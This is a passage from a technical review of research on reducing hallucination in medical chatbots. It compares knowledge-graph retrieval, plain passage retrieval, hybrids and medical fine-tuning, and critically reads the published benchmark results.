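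With any matching method, some questions will match nothing in the graph. In those cases, the models in the rare disease study answered from their weights, which brings back the risk of hallucination. Li and colleagues instead told their model to say that the evidence was insufficient.

### Reading summaries of communities

Following relations works poorly for a broad question such as "What are the main dangers for people on warfarin?", because the answer is spread over much of the graph. Microsoft's GraphRAG handles such questions by dividing the graph into communities (groups of closely connected entities) at several levels, from broad topics to narrow ones. A language model writes a summary of each community in advance.

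For a broad question, the system runs a "global search". It drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries, scores the drafts for relevance and combines the best. For a narrower question, it runs a "local search", which starts from the entities in the question and collects their relations and the summaries of their communities.

Global search can be expensive. In *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research through knowledge graphs* (2025), Xu, Feng and colleagues used it on 50 papers about Alzheimer's disease. The papers produced 67 communities at the broadest level, 298 at the second and 444 at the third. They estimate that including the two finer levels would add about $0.90 per question with GPT-4o.

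Summaries are also hard to check. Each one may combine facts from several papers, so a reader can't trace a statement to a particular paragraph. A summary of warfarin's dangers might leave out the exact limit on paracetamol. This makes global search a poor choice for questions about doses, though it may suit a researcher who wants an overview.

### Merging graph facts with passages

The Mayo Clinic's hybrid system puts graph facts and passages in one prompt and uses the graph to improve the passage search. If the graph links ibuprofen to NSAIDs, the system can search the passages again for "NSAID" and find a warning that the first search missed. It then merges everything it has found, removes duplicates and keeps the ten best items. If the hybrid gives no answer but plain retrieval does, the patient gets the answer from plain retrieval.

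### The Mayo Clinic comparison

Prabha and colleagues published the most direct medical comparison of these designs in September 2026. They tested graph retrieval alone, plain retrieval and the hybrid with the same documents and the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 250 questions they wrote, 200 were about routine recovery, 20 described emergencies and 30 were unrelated to surgery, such as requests for stock advice. Three clinicians who didn't know which system wrote each answer marked all 750 answers as correct or incorrect, and the majority verdict counted. They agreed closely (kappa 0.854).

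| | Graph only | Plain retrieval | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 250 questions | 56.0% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| Correct, 200 routine questions | 99 | 197 | 199 |
| Correct, 20 emergencies | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct refusals, 30 unrelated questions | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 2.70 | 4.64 | 4.73 |
| Context precision | 0.625 | 0.778 | 0.730 |
| Context recall | 0.703 | 0.796 | 0.851 |
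| Judged hallucination risk | 0.436 | 0.132 | 0.108 |
| Average time | 6.7 s | 4.6 s | 10.7 s |

The graph-only system did badly overall, getting every question about diet wrong but nine of the ten about pain management right. Prabha and colleagues blame the mismatch between patients' words and the names in the graph. That may not be the whole explanation, because the system also received the original text behind its facts, about eight pieces per question. Its context recall was only nine points below that of plain retrieval, which seems too small a gap to explain why it gave half as many correct answers.

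The graph-only system also abstained on only 0.8% of the questions, although 44% of its answers were wrong. A graph limits what a system can retrieve, but the model can still base its answer on the wrong facts.

The hybrid correctly answered every question that plain retrieval did, plus five more. If the two systems were equally good, each of those five would be equally likely to favour either system, and the chance of all five favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.062. Correcting for the three comparisons between systems raises this to 0.188, so the difference is not statistically significant. With only five disagreements, though, the test could not have detected a small real advantage.

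Three of the five extra correct answers were refusals of unrelated questions, and only two were better answers to the 220 medical questions. Refusing an unrelated question, such as a request for stock advice, doesn't require a graph of medical facts. Prabha and colleagues attribute the refusals to a filter that runs before any search. But all three systems had that filter, so it doesn't explain why plain retrieval refused three fewer unrelated questions.

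For 112 of the 250 questions (45%), the hybrid's final answer was the plain system's answer, word for word. According to the published procedure, this happens when the hybrid abstains and the plain answer scores higher. If that is the only trigger, the hybrid's own attempt produced no answer for at least these 112 questions. This is uncertain, because other parts of the paper describe the rule more loosely. Reusing the plain system's answers may also help explain why the hybrid correctly answered every question that plain retrieval got right.

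The hallucination figures are weaker evidence than the clinicians' marks because Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the answers and judged them against the reference answers. It flagged 33 of the plain system's answers (a risk of 0.132), 27 of the hybrid's and 109 of the graph-only system's. The difference between plain retrieval and the hybrid was not significant (adjusted p = 0.771). Prabha and colleagues estimate a risk of 0.089 for the answers that the hybrid didn't borrow, but this assumes that the borrowed answers were as risky as the plain system's average. If the hybrid borrowed mainly on hard questions, the remaining questions were easier, and plain retrieval would have done better on them too.

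The study also does not show that the graph caused the hybrid's higher context recall. The hybrid searched the passages twice and could use ten items instead of eight, and a plain system allowed to do the same might have matched its recall. The researchers also used 50 of the 250 questions to choose the settings, which may have raised all the scores a little.

Neither system was safe in emergencies, as both missed a quarter of them, including a hot, swollen, painful leg (a possible blood clot) and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. The graph had a "requires escalation to" relation for such cases, but the hybrid handled no more of them correctly than plain retrieval did.

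### MedGraphRAG's three layers

The Mayo Clinic graph was simple, and a more elaborate one might do better. In *Medical Graph RAG*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built MedGraphRAG, a system with three linked layers. The top layer comes from the user's own documents, such as patient records. The middle one comes from medical papers and textbooks, and the bottom one is UMLS, a large dictionary of medical terms and their relations. The system links an entity in one layer to an entity in the next if their descriptions have similar embeddings. These links connect a drug in a patient's record to published evidence about it and to its definition.

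The system labels each part of the graph with tags such as symptoms and medication, then groups similar parts under broader tags. To search the graph, it works down from the broad tags to the most relevant part and drafts an answer from the entities there. It then works back up, revising the draft with the broader summaries.

Wu and colleagues compared MedGraphRAG with plain retrieval, ordinary GraphRAG and the models without retrieval. The table shows accuracy on the MedQA exam and on PubHealth, which tests whether a model can judge if health claims are true.

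| | Model alone | Plain retrieval | Ordinary GraphRAG | MedGraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MedQA | 78.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4, PubHealth | 70.9% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, MedQA | 59.8% | 64.3% | 64.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, PubHealth | 53.2% | 59.6% | 61.0% | 77.6% |

Ordinary GraphRAG was hardly better than plain retrieval. With GPT-4, the two scored within one point on all 11 tests, so MedGraphRAG's advantage must come from something more specific than using a graph. When Wu and colleagues added MedGraphRAG's parts one at a time, linking its three layers produced the largest gain on two of three exams.

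It isn't clear whether the other methods could search the same papers and dictionary in the main comparison. Wu and colleagues write that all methods had the same "RAG data", their term for the patient records. In a separate test with GPT-4, they gave every method the papers and dictionary too. Plain retrieval gained less than 2% from the papers and less than 1% from the dictionary, while MedGraphRAG gained more than 6% and 8% respectively. This suggests that the retrieval method matters, at least for exam questions.

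The paper also reports that MedGraphRAG beat extensively fine-tuned medical models, including Med-PaLM 2 and Med-Gemini, but it has no table of their scores. Those models differ from GPT-4 in many other ways, so the result wouldn't show that a graph is better than fine-tuning.

None of these tests counts invented statements in free text. Seven clinicians and five laypeople did rate longer answers. On one set of questions, they gave MedGraphRAG 94 for correctness, compared with 88 to 91 for three other systems that cite sources, but the comparison did not include plain retrieval.

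### Studies that compared a graph only with a bare model

Three other medical studies did not include a plain retrieval system in their comparisons, so they can show that a graph is better than no retrieval, but not that it was worth building instead of a passage search.

The influenza study has the most striking result for hallucination. Li and colleagues put 80 questions to the model DeepSeek-Flash with and without their graph, and three blinded experts graded the answers. The experts reached a clear verdict on 78 of the 80 pairs. In those pairs, they found unsupported statements in 11 answers without the graph and in none with it. Zero out of 78 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.6%.

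The graph system's average accuracy was only 3.05 out of 5, compared with 2.02 for the model alone, and its completeness was 3.11. The system was instructed to use only the graph and to say when the evidence was insufficient. Replies saying so could explain why it scored so modestly even though no invented content was detected, but the published results don't include a count of them.

The questions also favoured the graph. The researchers wrote them from the publications they had used to build it. Twenty of the 80 asked where a piece of evidence came from, which a model could hardly answer without access to the sources. Plain retrieval with the same instructions might have done equally well.

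Song and colleagues tested two ways of searching a graph of rare diseases. The one they call "Vector RAG" isn't plain retrieval, because it searches for similar entities in the graph rather than for passages. The table shows average accuracy when eight models had to name the disease without a list of options.

| Source of the cases | Model alone | Graph, query written by the model | Graph, nearest entities |
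|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers (cases in the graph) | 54.6% | 75.7% | 87.7% |
| Expert database (cases not in the graph) | 41.8% | 48.3% | 63.6% |

The second row better indicates how the system would perform with a new patient. Searching for the nearest entities still raised accuracy by 22 points, a large gain for diseases that few doctors ever see. But these models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more accurate on rare diseases without retrieval.

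The Alzheimer's study doesn't measure hallucination, despite its title. Xu and colleagues put 70 questions written by researchers to each graph system and to GPT-4o alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then chose between each graph system's answer and GPT-4o's, based on comprehensiveness, diversity, directness and "empowerment" (how well an answer helps the reader make an informed judgement). The published results include no accuracy score.

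Microsoft's GraphRAG generally won on comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment. LightRAG, a cheaper system that searches the graph by keyword and skips the summaries, mostly lost on these and won only on directness. Xu and colleagues found that LightRAG often used "Alzheimer's disease" as its keyword, which is useless in a collection where every paper is about Alzheimer's. A chatbot for an anticoagulation clinic could easily have the same problem with "warfarin".

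Even the wins for GraphRAG are doubtful, because the judge's instructions stated which answer came from the graph system and always put that answer first. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much order can matter. When GPT-4o judged which of two summaries was more comprehensive, it preferred the graph system's summary 97% of the time when that summary came first and 12% of the time when it came second.

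### Plain and graph retrieval on general text

Han and colleagues compared graph systems with plain retrieval on general text, such as news and encyclopedia articles, rather than medical text. They tested several graph designs with the same answering models. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Natural Questions mostly needs a single fact, while HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG need facts from several places. Scores for Natural Questions and HotpotQA are F1, which here measures overlap with the correct answer, and the last two columns show accuracy.

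| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG | MultiHop-RAG questions with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% | 96.0% |
| Graph facts only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| Communities, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Communities, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% | 19.3% |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% | 85.7% |

Plain retrieval was best when the answer required a single fact, and the better graph systems had a small lead when it required several. HippoRAG2, which uses a graph to choose passages and then gives the model the original text, did best on both tests that required several facts. Graph facts alone did badly on everything except questions with no answer. The Mayo Clinic results were similar. A graph alone did poorly, and a graph combined with text did about as well as plain retrieval or slightly better.

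The last column bears most directly on hallucination. It covers questions that the collection can't answer, where the correct response is to report that the answer is missing. Plain retrieval did this 96% of the time, and global search only 19%. A set of broad summaries nearly always contains something related to the question, and the model seems to treat it as an answer. A medical team that chooses a graph system for its coverage should therefore test it on questions that its documents can't answer.

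Some of graph retrieval's advantage on multi-step questions came from giving the model more text. On MultiHop-RAG, the graph system's local search supplied an average of 9,770 tokens, compared with 3,631 for plain retrieval. Han and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-70B and had plain retrieval supply about as much text as the graph system. Plain retrieval's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 71.0%, compared with 71.2% for the graph system. The graph system kept a clear lead only on questions about the order of events, with 49.1% against 43.7%. Retrieving more passages is much easier than building a graph, so it makes sense to try that first.

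The two methods also worked on different questions. The smaller model answered 13.6% of the MultiHop-RAG questions correctly only with local search and 11.6% only with plain retrieval. Giving the larger model the results of both searches improved on the best single method by 6.4%. These results support a hybrid better than the Mayo Clinic results do, but they apply to questions that need several facts, and many patients' questions need only one.

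### Relations that join more than two entities

An ordinary relation joins two entities, but medical facts often involve more. The patient in the warfarin example has a raised risk of bleeding from warfarin, ibuprofen and recent surgery together. An ordinary graph can record each pair, but it can't record the combination as a single relation. *Combating LLM Hallucinations using Hypergraph-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a hypergraph, in which one relation can join any number of entities.

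The researchers tested their system, Hyper-RAG, on a collection of neurology texts and compared it with other methods, including plain retrieval. With GPT-4o mini, the average quality score was 73.7 out of 100 for the model alone and 78.6 with plain retrieval. Adding relations between pairs raised the score to 82.6, and adding the larger relations as well raised it to 84.2. Most of the improvement over plain retrieval came from the pairs, although the larger relations did slightly better than pairs when the researchers tested each type separately with the passages.

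The score is an average of comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment, logic and readability. The abstract calls it accuracy, but a fluent answer with a wrong dose could do well on all five. In the results section, 6.3% and 6.0% are the gains of GraphRAG and LightRAG over the models alone, but the abstract gives them as Hyper-RAG's gains over those two methods. Hyper-RAG may well produce fuller answers, but the study isn't evidence that it reduces hallucination.

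### Errors in the graph

Building a graph can introduce errors, probably most often by leaving out facts. Han and colleagues built their graphs with GPT-4o-mini, and only about 65% of the correct answers in two question sets appeared as entities, so no search of the entities could have found the rest. Plain retrieval, which keeps all the text, returned passages containing the correct answer 87–89% of the time.

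Wrong or vague relations may do more harm, because a short fact looks certain. Prabha and colleagues give "fever, expected after, wound infection" as an example from their graph. A model could take "expected" to mean normal, when the fever is a sign that the patient needs treatment. Including the original text would make this mistake less likely. In the Hyper-RAG study, systems that received only the extracted relations scored lower than those that also received the passages. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model's descriptions of the relations may contain hallucinations.

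Using a better model to extract the graph can raise accuracy, but it can also make the answering model worse at recognising questions with no answer. When Han and colleagues built the graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on MultiHop-RAG rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but Llama-3.1-8B's didn't improve. Both models did worse on questions with no answer, where the 70B model's score fell from 88.7% to 81.1%. A fuller graph supplies more related facts, which may make a model less likely to abstain, just as extra passages can.

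Before testing any answers, a builder should take a random sample of relations from the graph and ask a clinician to compare each with its source. The clinician should also check whether some important facts from the documents appear in the graph, because reviewing only the relations already there won't show what is missing.

### The cost of building and updating

Han and colleagues built an index for plain retrieval in 135 seconds on one collection. The two graphs they timed took 5,560 and 7,702 seconds, or 41 and 57 times as long. On another collection, HippoRAG2 used 220.6 million tokens in total, compared with 32.9 million for plain retrieval. Searching a graph can also be slower. In the Hyper-RAG study, a search took 0.03 seconds with plain retrieval, 0.7 with Hyper-RAG and 2.8 with GraphRAG. These delays matter less than the cost of paying clinicians to check the extracted facts.

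A graph is also harder to update. When a guideline changes, the builder of a plain system only has to replace the old passages. With a graph, the builder must find every relation taken from the old text, remove or correct it, and check whether another source still supports it. LightRAG can add new documents to an existing graph, but according to Xu and colleagues, Microsoft's GraphRAG has to index the whole collection again because new facts can change the communities and their summaries.

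Li and colleagues designed a procedure for updates. Each new fact would go through the same extraction and checking as the original ones, and a person would decide whether it was new, changed or in conflict with an existing fact. The system would mark old facts as inactive instead of deleting them, so a clinician could see what the advice had been on a given date. They have not yet reported how much work this takes.

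## What supervised fine-tuning on medical text changes

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas retrieval uses a passage collection or graph outside the model, which developers can read and correct. Fine-tuning is a fairly reliable way to change how a model writes but a poor way to add facts. Training a model on many facts that are new to it can also make it less accurate on questions it could already answer correctly.

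### The training procedure

Each training example pairs a question with a good answer, such as the patient's question about ibuprofen after surgery and a reply from an anticoagulation clinic. The training program shows the model the question and the first part of the reply, then checks how much probability the model gives to the reply's actual next token. It repeats this for every token and adds up the results:

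loss = −Σ log p(answer token | question, earlier answer tokens)

A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gives 0.05 adds about 3. The program adjusts the weights to lower the loss, then moves on to more pairs.

The training loss gives a dose no more weight than any other word. Suppose a reply has 60 tokens, one of which states a dose. If training raises the probability of each of the other 59 tokens from 0.5 to 0.7, the loss falls by about 20 (59 × ln 1.4). If it raises the probability of the dose from 0.05 to 0.9, the loss falls by about 3. A model can therefore achieve a low loss by imitating the style of clinical replies while still getting doses wrong.

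Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter beside them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training changes 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly, so a builder can easily compare the two.

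An epoch is one pass through the training pairs. After too many epochs, the model memorises the pairs and gets worse at new questions. Builders therefore keep some pairs out of training as a validation set and stop when the loss on that set stops falling. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, trained adapters for up to ten epochs and stopped after the first epoch that brought no improvement. Like training loss, validation loss can fail to reveal wrong doses, so a medical team should also count the false claims in the model's answers.

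### Style and format are easy to teach

*Gradual Learning* (2024) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning mainly taught models the style of the examples. Repetition would explain why models learn style so much faster than facts. Every reply from a clinic shares its tone, layout and vocabulary, so every training pair shifts the weights in much the same direction, but a rare dose may appear in only one pair.

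Some of the apparent medical skill of fine-tuned models may be skill at answering in the expected form. Jeong and colleagues tested Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical model built from Llama-2-70B. The base model had no training in following instructions, while Clinical-Camel had learned from conversations and exam questions as well as medical articles. On eight sets of questions about patients' notes, Clinical-Camel did significantly better than its base on seven and tied on the other. The researchers then added three worked examples to the prompt to show the models what form the answer should take. On the three sets where the notes were short enough to allow this, Clinical-Camel did worse than its base on two and tied on the third.

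Fine-tuning can also teach a model when to refuse. A clinic might include training pairs that answer a description of heavy bleeding with advice to call an ambulance, or that answer a question with "I don't know". It is hard to choose which questions should get a refusal, because the choice depends on what the particular model can answer correctly.

### Why new facts might teach a model to guess

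Suppose a clinic's reply in the fine-tuning data tells a patient to restart warfarin 12 hours after a minor procedure. If the base model already favours that figure, fine-tuning strengthens an existing association. If the figure is the clinic's own rule and was absent from the base model's training data, the weights don't favour 12 over 24 or 48, but fine-tuning still raises the probability of "12 hours". Over thousands of such pairs, the model may learn to answer timing questions with a definite number whether or not its weights contain one.

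This argument assumes that the habit spreads to other questions. If a model stored each new fact and changed in no other way, it would know more and be no more likely to invent anything. Several researchers had proposed the argument by 2023. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) posed the practical problem of how best to teach a trained model the contents of a given collection of text. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which reviews the evidence, counts that paper among the early studies indicating that new knowledge can trigger hallucinations.

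The first careful test came from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" They first had to find out what the model knew. They put each question to it in ten different prompts, and for each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. This let them sort the questions into four groups:

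- "Highly known": the most probable answer was always right (24% of questions).
- "Maybe known": the most probable answer was right for some prompts but not others (23%).
- "Weakly known": only a sampled answer was ever right (17%).
- "Unknown": no answer was ever right (36%).

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the unknown ones, accuracy fell. A simple equation fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

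accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the examples are unknown to the model, learning all of them should lower its accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the experiment, the accuracy of a model trained on that mixture fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs, almost exactly as predicted. Learning unknown examples also made the model worse on other subjects, though the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are made it worse at questions about who founded a company.

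Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one group of facts at a time. The table shows its accuracy on all the test questions and on those about highly known facts.

| Training facts | All questions, at the peak | All questions, after 50 epochs | Highly known facts, at the peak | Highly known facts, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
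| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

Before training, the model answered the highly known questions correctly in every prompt, but after 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, it got 44% of these questions wrong. The best training set contained facts that the model knew unreliably, which suggests that fine-tuning can improve a model's access to what it already knows, as well as its style. For a medical team, the most useful training examples may be questions that the base model answers correctly only when they are worded in certain ways.

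The unknown examples did little harm to a model that stopped training early. When accuracy peaked, removing them from the training set made almost no difference. The harm was greater later in training, but few builders would train for 50 epochs. The study also tested only one model, on non-medical questions with one-phrase answers, and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination.

### Later tests and rival explanations

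*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports the same pattern. Within one or two epochs, the model had learned the question-and-answer format and reached 93% accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set. As it began to learn unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers repeated the training without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level, so fine-tuning reduced it in this experiment only when the model was learning new facts.

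Other researchers have found similar effects in longer answers, which are closer to what a chatbot writes. Gekhman and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that compared training on answers a language model wrote alone with training on answers the same model wrote using retrieval. The answers written with retrieval produced a less factual model, probably because the retrieved text contained facts that the model didn't know. Medical teams could easily make the same mistake by having a strong model write training answers from current guidelines, which may fill the training set with unfamiliar facts.

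The cause of the damage is less clear. Gekhman and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learns to answer without support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* attributes the damage to forgetting, in which storing new facts disturbs old ones. The 2025 review adds that a fine-tuned model tends to answer questions it can't answer correctly by imitating the replies it saw for unknown facts in training, and that newly learned answers become more probable in contexts where they don't belong. For example, a chatbot that had just learned about a new anticoagulant might name it in answers about other drugs.

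The drop in accuracy on highly known facts is hard to explain by a habit of guessing alone, because a model that could still recall a fact easily wouldn't have to guess. Forgetting, or interference from new answers, probably contributes. Several of these processes could operate together, and the experiments so far don't separate them well.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, which requires no extra resources. Gekhman and colleagues warn that this may work less well when the training set mixes many tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

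A builder can also remove the unknown facts before training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) calls this general approach knowledge-aligned fine-tuning and treats several published remedies as approximations to it. Sorting known facts from unknown ones takes a lot of computing. Gekhman and colleagues ran the model 170 times per question, and at that rate a clinic with 3,000 training replies of eight claims each would need about four million short runs. It would also need a reliable way to split the replies into claims and check whether the model's answers match them. Fewer runs per claim would take less computing but would classify more known facts as unknown.

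Another option is to keep the unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the training set in which half the questions were unknown. The table restates their results at the peak of training as shares of all test questions.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
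| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, while correct answers fell by about seven percentage points. For questions about drug doses, most clinicians would probably accept that trade-off. Longer training also no longer reduced accuracy on the answered questions, which was 61.8% both at its peak and after 50 epochs.

Joren and colleagues had much less success than Gekhman and colleagues when they trained models to abstain, possibly because Gekhman and colleagues chose the refusals by testing what their own model knew. Refusals chosen for one model may not suit another, so a clinic that changes its base model should test the new model on the questions again.

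Researchers who attribute hallucination after fine-tuning to forgetting have tried limiting how much training changes the weights that store facts. This could protect old knowledge, but it also restricts the learning of new facts. Early stopping, filtering and training on "I don't know" answers have the same limitation, because they prevent hallucination largely by not teaching the new facts. None of these methods helps a developer who wants to teach the model a hospital's own protocol.

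### Medical models against general ones

Many published medical models have had more training than a clinic could provide. Developers trained some on medical questions and answers, and gave others continued pretraining, which applies the same kind of loss to running text, such as research papers, instead of to replies. If either kind of training reduced hallucination, these models should hallucinate less than general ones.

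In one comparison of 11 models on seven hallucination tasks, the median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for the seven general models and 51.3% for the four medical ones, a difference of 25.2 points (95% confidence interval 18.7 to 31.3). A Mann-Whitney test, which compares each general model with each medical one, showed that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings.

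The general models did better, but this does not show that medical training made the others worse. The published description of the medical group includes PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlpaCare-13B, small models built from early versions of Llama. The general models included o1-preview, GPT-4o and several versions of Gemini, which are newer and almost certainly much larger. None of the medical models was built from any of these general models. Physicians who examined the remaining errors traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge, and newer general models have been trained extensively in reasoning.

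The choice of tasks may have widened the gap. Four of the benchmark's seven tasks require a model to match research papers with their titles, web links or PubMed identification numbers, a skill of little use to patients. These pairings are arbitrary facts, and a model with more capacity should remember more of them.

The medical models' age can't fully explain their low scores, because the group included MedGemma, which Google released in 2025. MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step. But MedGemma is much smaller than Google's leading models, so its low score could come from its size, its medical training or both.

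Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, found a small difference in the opposite direction. They gave 15 models 131 medical prompts that had previously made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate. The two medical models, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1, hallucinated in 64% of their answers, compared with 67% for the general models.

A three-point gap is too small to mean much. With 131 prompts, the sampling error on one model's rate is about eight points either way, and the paper tested only two medical models. An automatic detector made of several OpenAI models judged the answers, and it had correctly judged 81.9% of the answers in a test set. The paper also gives an overall average of 74% in places, although its figures for proprietary and open models imply about 67%. Because the prompts were chosen for their difficulty, none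 of these rates describes ordinary use.

### Comparing a medical model with its own base

Any gap between a medical model and an unrelated general model has two parts:

medical − general = (medical − its base) + (its base − general)

The effect of medical training is the difference between a medical model's score and its own base model's score. The two medians differ by about 25 points, roughly the gap there would be between a medical model at 51% and a general one at 77%. If the medical model's base scored 45%, medical training added six points, and the base was 32 points below the general model. If the base scored 60%, training removed nine points. The gap between the medical and general models is the same in both cases.

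Jeong and colleagues measured the first bracket directly by comparing ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, against models of the same design and size that differed only in medical training. To make the comparison fair, they chose a prompt for each model separately. For tests with worked examples, they tried 110 combinations of format and examples on validation questions and kept the best one for each model. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant. Three of the medical models had already trained on the medical knowledge questions, so the first two rows of the table leave them out.

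| Type of question | Worked examples in the prompt | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Patients' notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Patients' notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

In every row, the medical models did worse than their base models more often than they did better. On medical knowledge, only BioMistral-7B outperformed its base model with both kinds of prompt. At the other extreme, BioMedGPT-LM-7B did worse than its base model in 92.3% of the comparisons that used three examples in the prompt.

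Many of the losses reflect trouble with the answer format rather than lost knowledge. In another version of the test, the models could output only the letter of an answer. On medical knowledge questions without worked examples, the medical model was then worse in 14.6% of comparisons, down from 34.8%, and better in 16.9%, up from 9.0%. On this evidence, medical training had almost no effect on what the models knew and often made them less reliable at giving the answer in the required form. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models may already have trained on much of the same medical text.

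Earlier papers reported better results partly because of how they made their comparisons. Jeong and colleagues examined the papers behind nine medical models, two of which also process images. Three of the papers didn't compare the medical model with its base model, and none tested whether the gains could be due to chance. When Jeong and colleagues gave a medical model and its base model the same prompt, chosen to suit the medical model, medical training looked more useful than it was.

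They also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. Starting from the medical model raised accuracy on medical knowledge by a statistically significant average of 1.6%, but did not significantly improve accuracy on patients' notes. A clinic that plans to fine-tune a model would therefore gain little by starting from a medical one.

This study is the best evidence on what medical training does, but all its questions had fixed answers, so it didn't measure how much false information the models produce in free text. The medical models date from 2023 and 2024, and most of them had continued pretraining on articles rather than fine-tuning on replies. Better data or a newer base model could produce a different result.

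Pan and colleagues report that MedGemma hallucinated significantly less than its base model, Gemma 3, in every category of error they examined. Medical training apparently helped, since Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes the 27-billion-parameter text version as trained only on medical text. The comparison is more relevant to hallucination than any exam score because it used free-text answers and compared a model with its own base. However, it covered only one pair of models, tested on 131 prompts with an imperfect detector.

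Medical training doesn't necessarily help a model judge other answers either. Pandit and colleagues found that general models could outperform medically fine-tuned ones at detecting false medical answers when both received the relevant knowledge in the prompt. Training for the exact task seems to help more. *MedHal* (2025) provides examples of true and false medical statements for training detectors. The medical model OpenBioLLM-8B reached an average F1 score of 0.67 after training on them, apparently 0.26 higher than before. Fine-tuning should work well for recognising false statements in a given format, because thousands of training examples share that task.

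### Risks after the model goes into use

A fine-tuned model does not update after training ends. When the guidance on warfarin changes, someone has to find and rewrite every training reply that contains the old advice, then retrain the model and repeat the tests. If they miss a few old replies, the model will train on both versions. The new advice is also likely to be unknown to the base model, and unknown facts do the most damage once the model learns them. The base model may also have been trained on thousands of web pages containing the old advice, and twenty corrected replies may not be enough to displace it.

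Training for a narrow purpose can weaken abilities that nobody thought to test. On patients' notes, BioMedGPT-LM-7B often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text, and without worked examples it did worse than its base model on every test set. Fine-tuning may also weaken the safety protections that developers added using human feedback, according to earlier research cited in *FineTuneBench* (2024). A clinic that trains a model only on helpful replies should therefore check that the model still refuses dangerous requests and still sends emergencies to hospital. The clinic should also run the base model on the same questions, with equally careful prompts, because otherwise it can't tell which faults the training caused.

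Fine-tuning on medical text may leave other weaknesses in place. When Pan and colleagues changed the instructions of a medical exam from "only one option is correct" to "more than one option can be correct", the scores of both Gemma 3 and MedGemma fell by more than 35%. Medical training had therefore not removed the base model's sensitivity to a small change in wording.

Finally, a fine-tuned model can't identify the source of a statement, because its weights don't record which training reply, if any, the statement came from. Adding references to the training replies could make this worse. The model will quickly learn the format that references share, but each reference is an arbitrary fact that appears only a few times, so it is harder to learn. The model would then probably end its answers with convincing references, some of which don't exist.

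## Fine-tuning, retrieval and both together on the same questions

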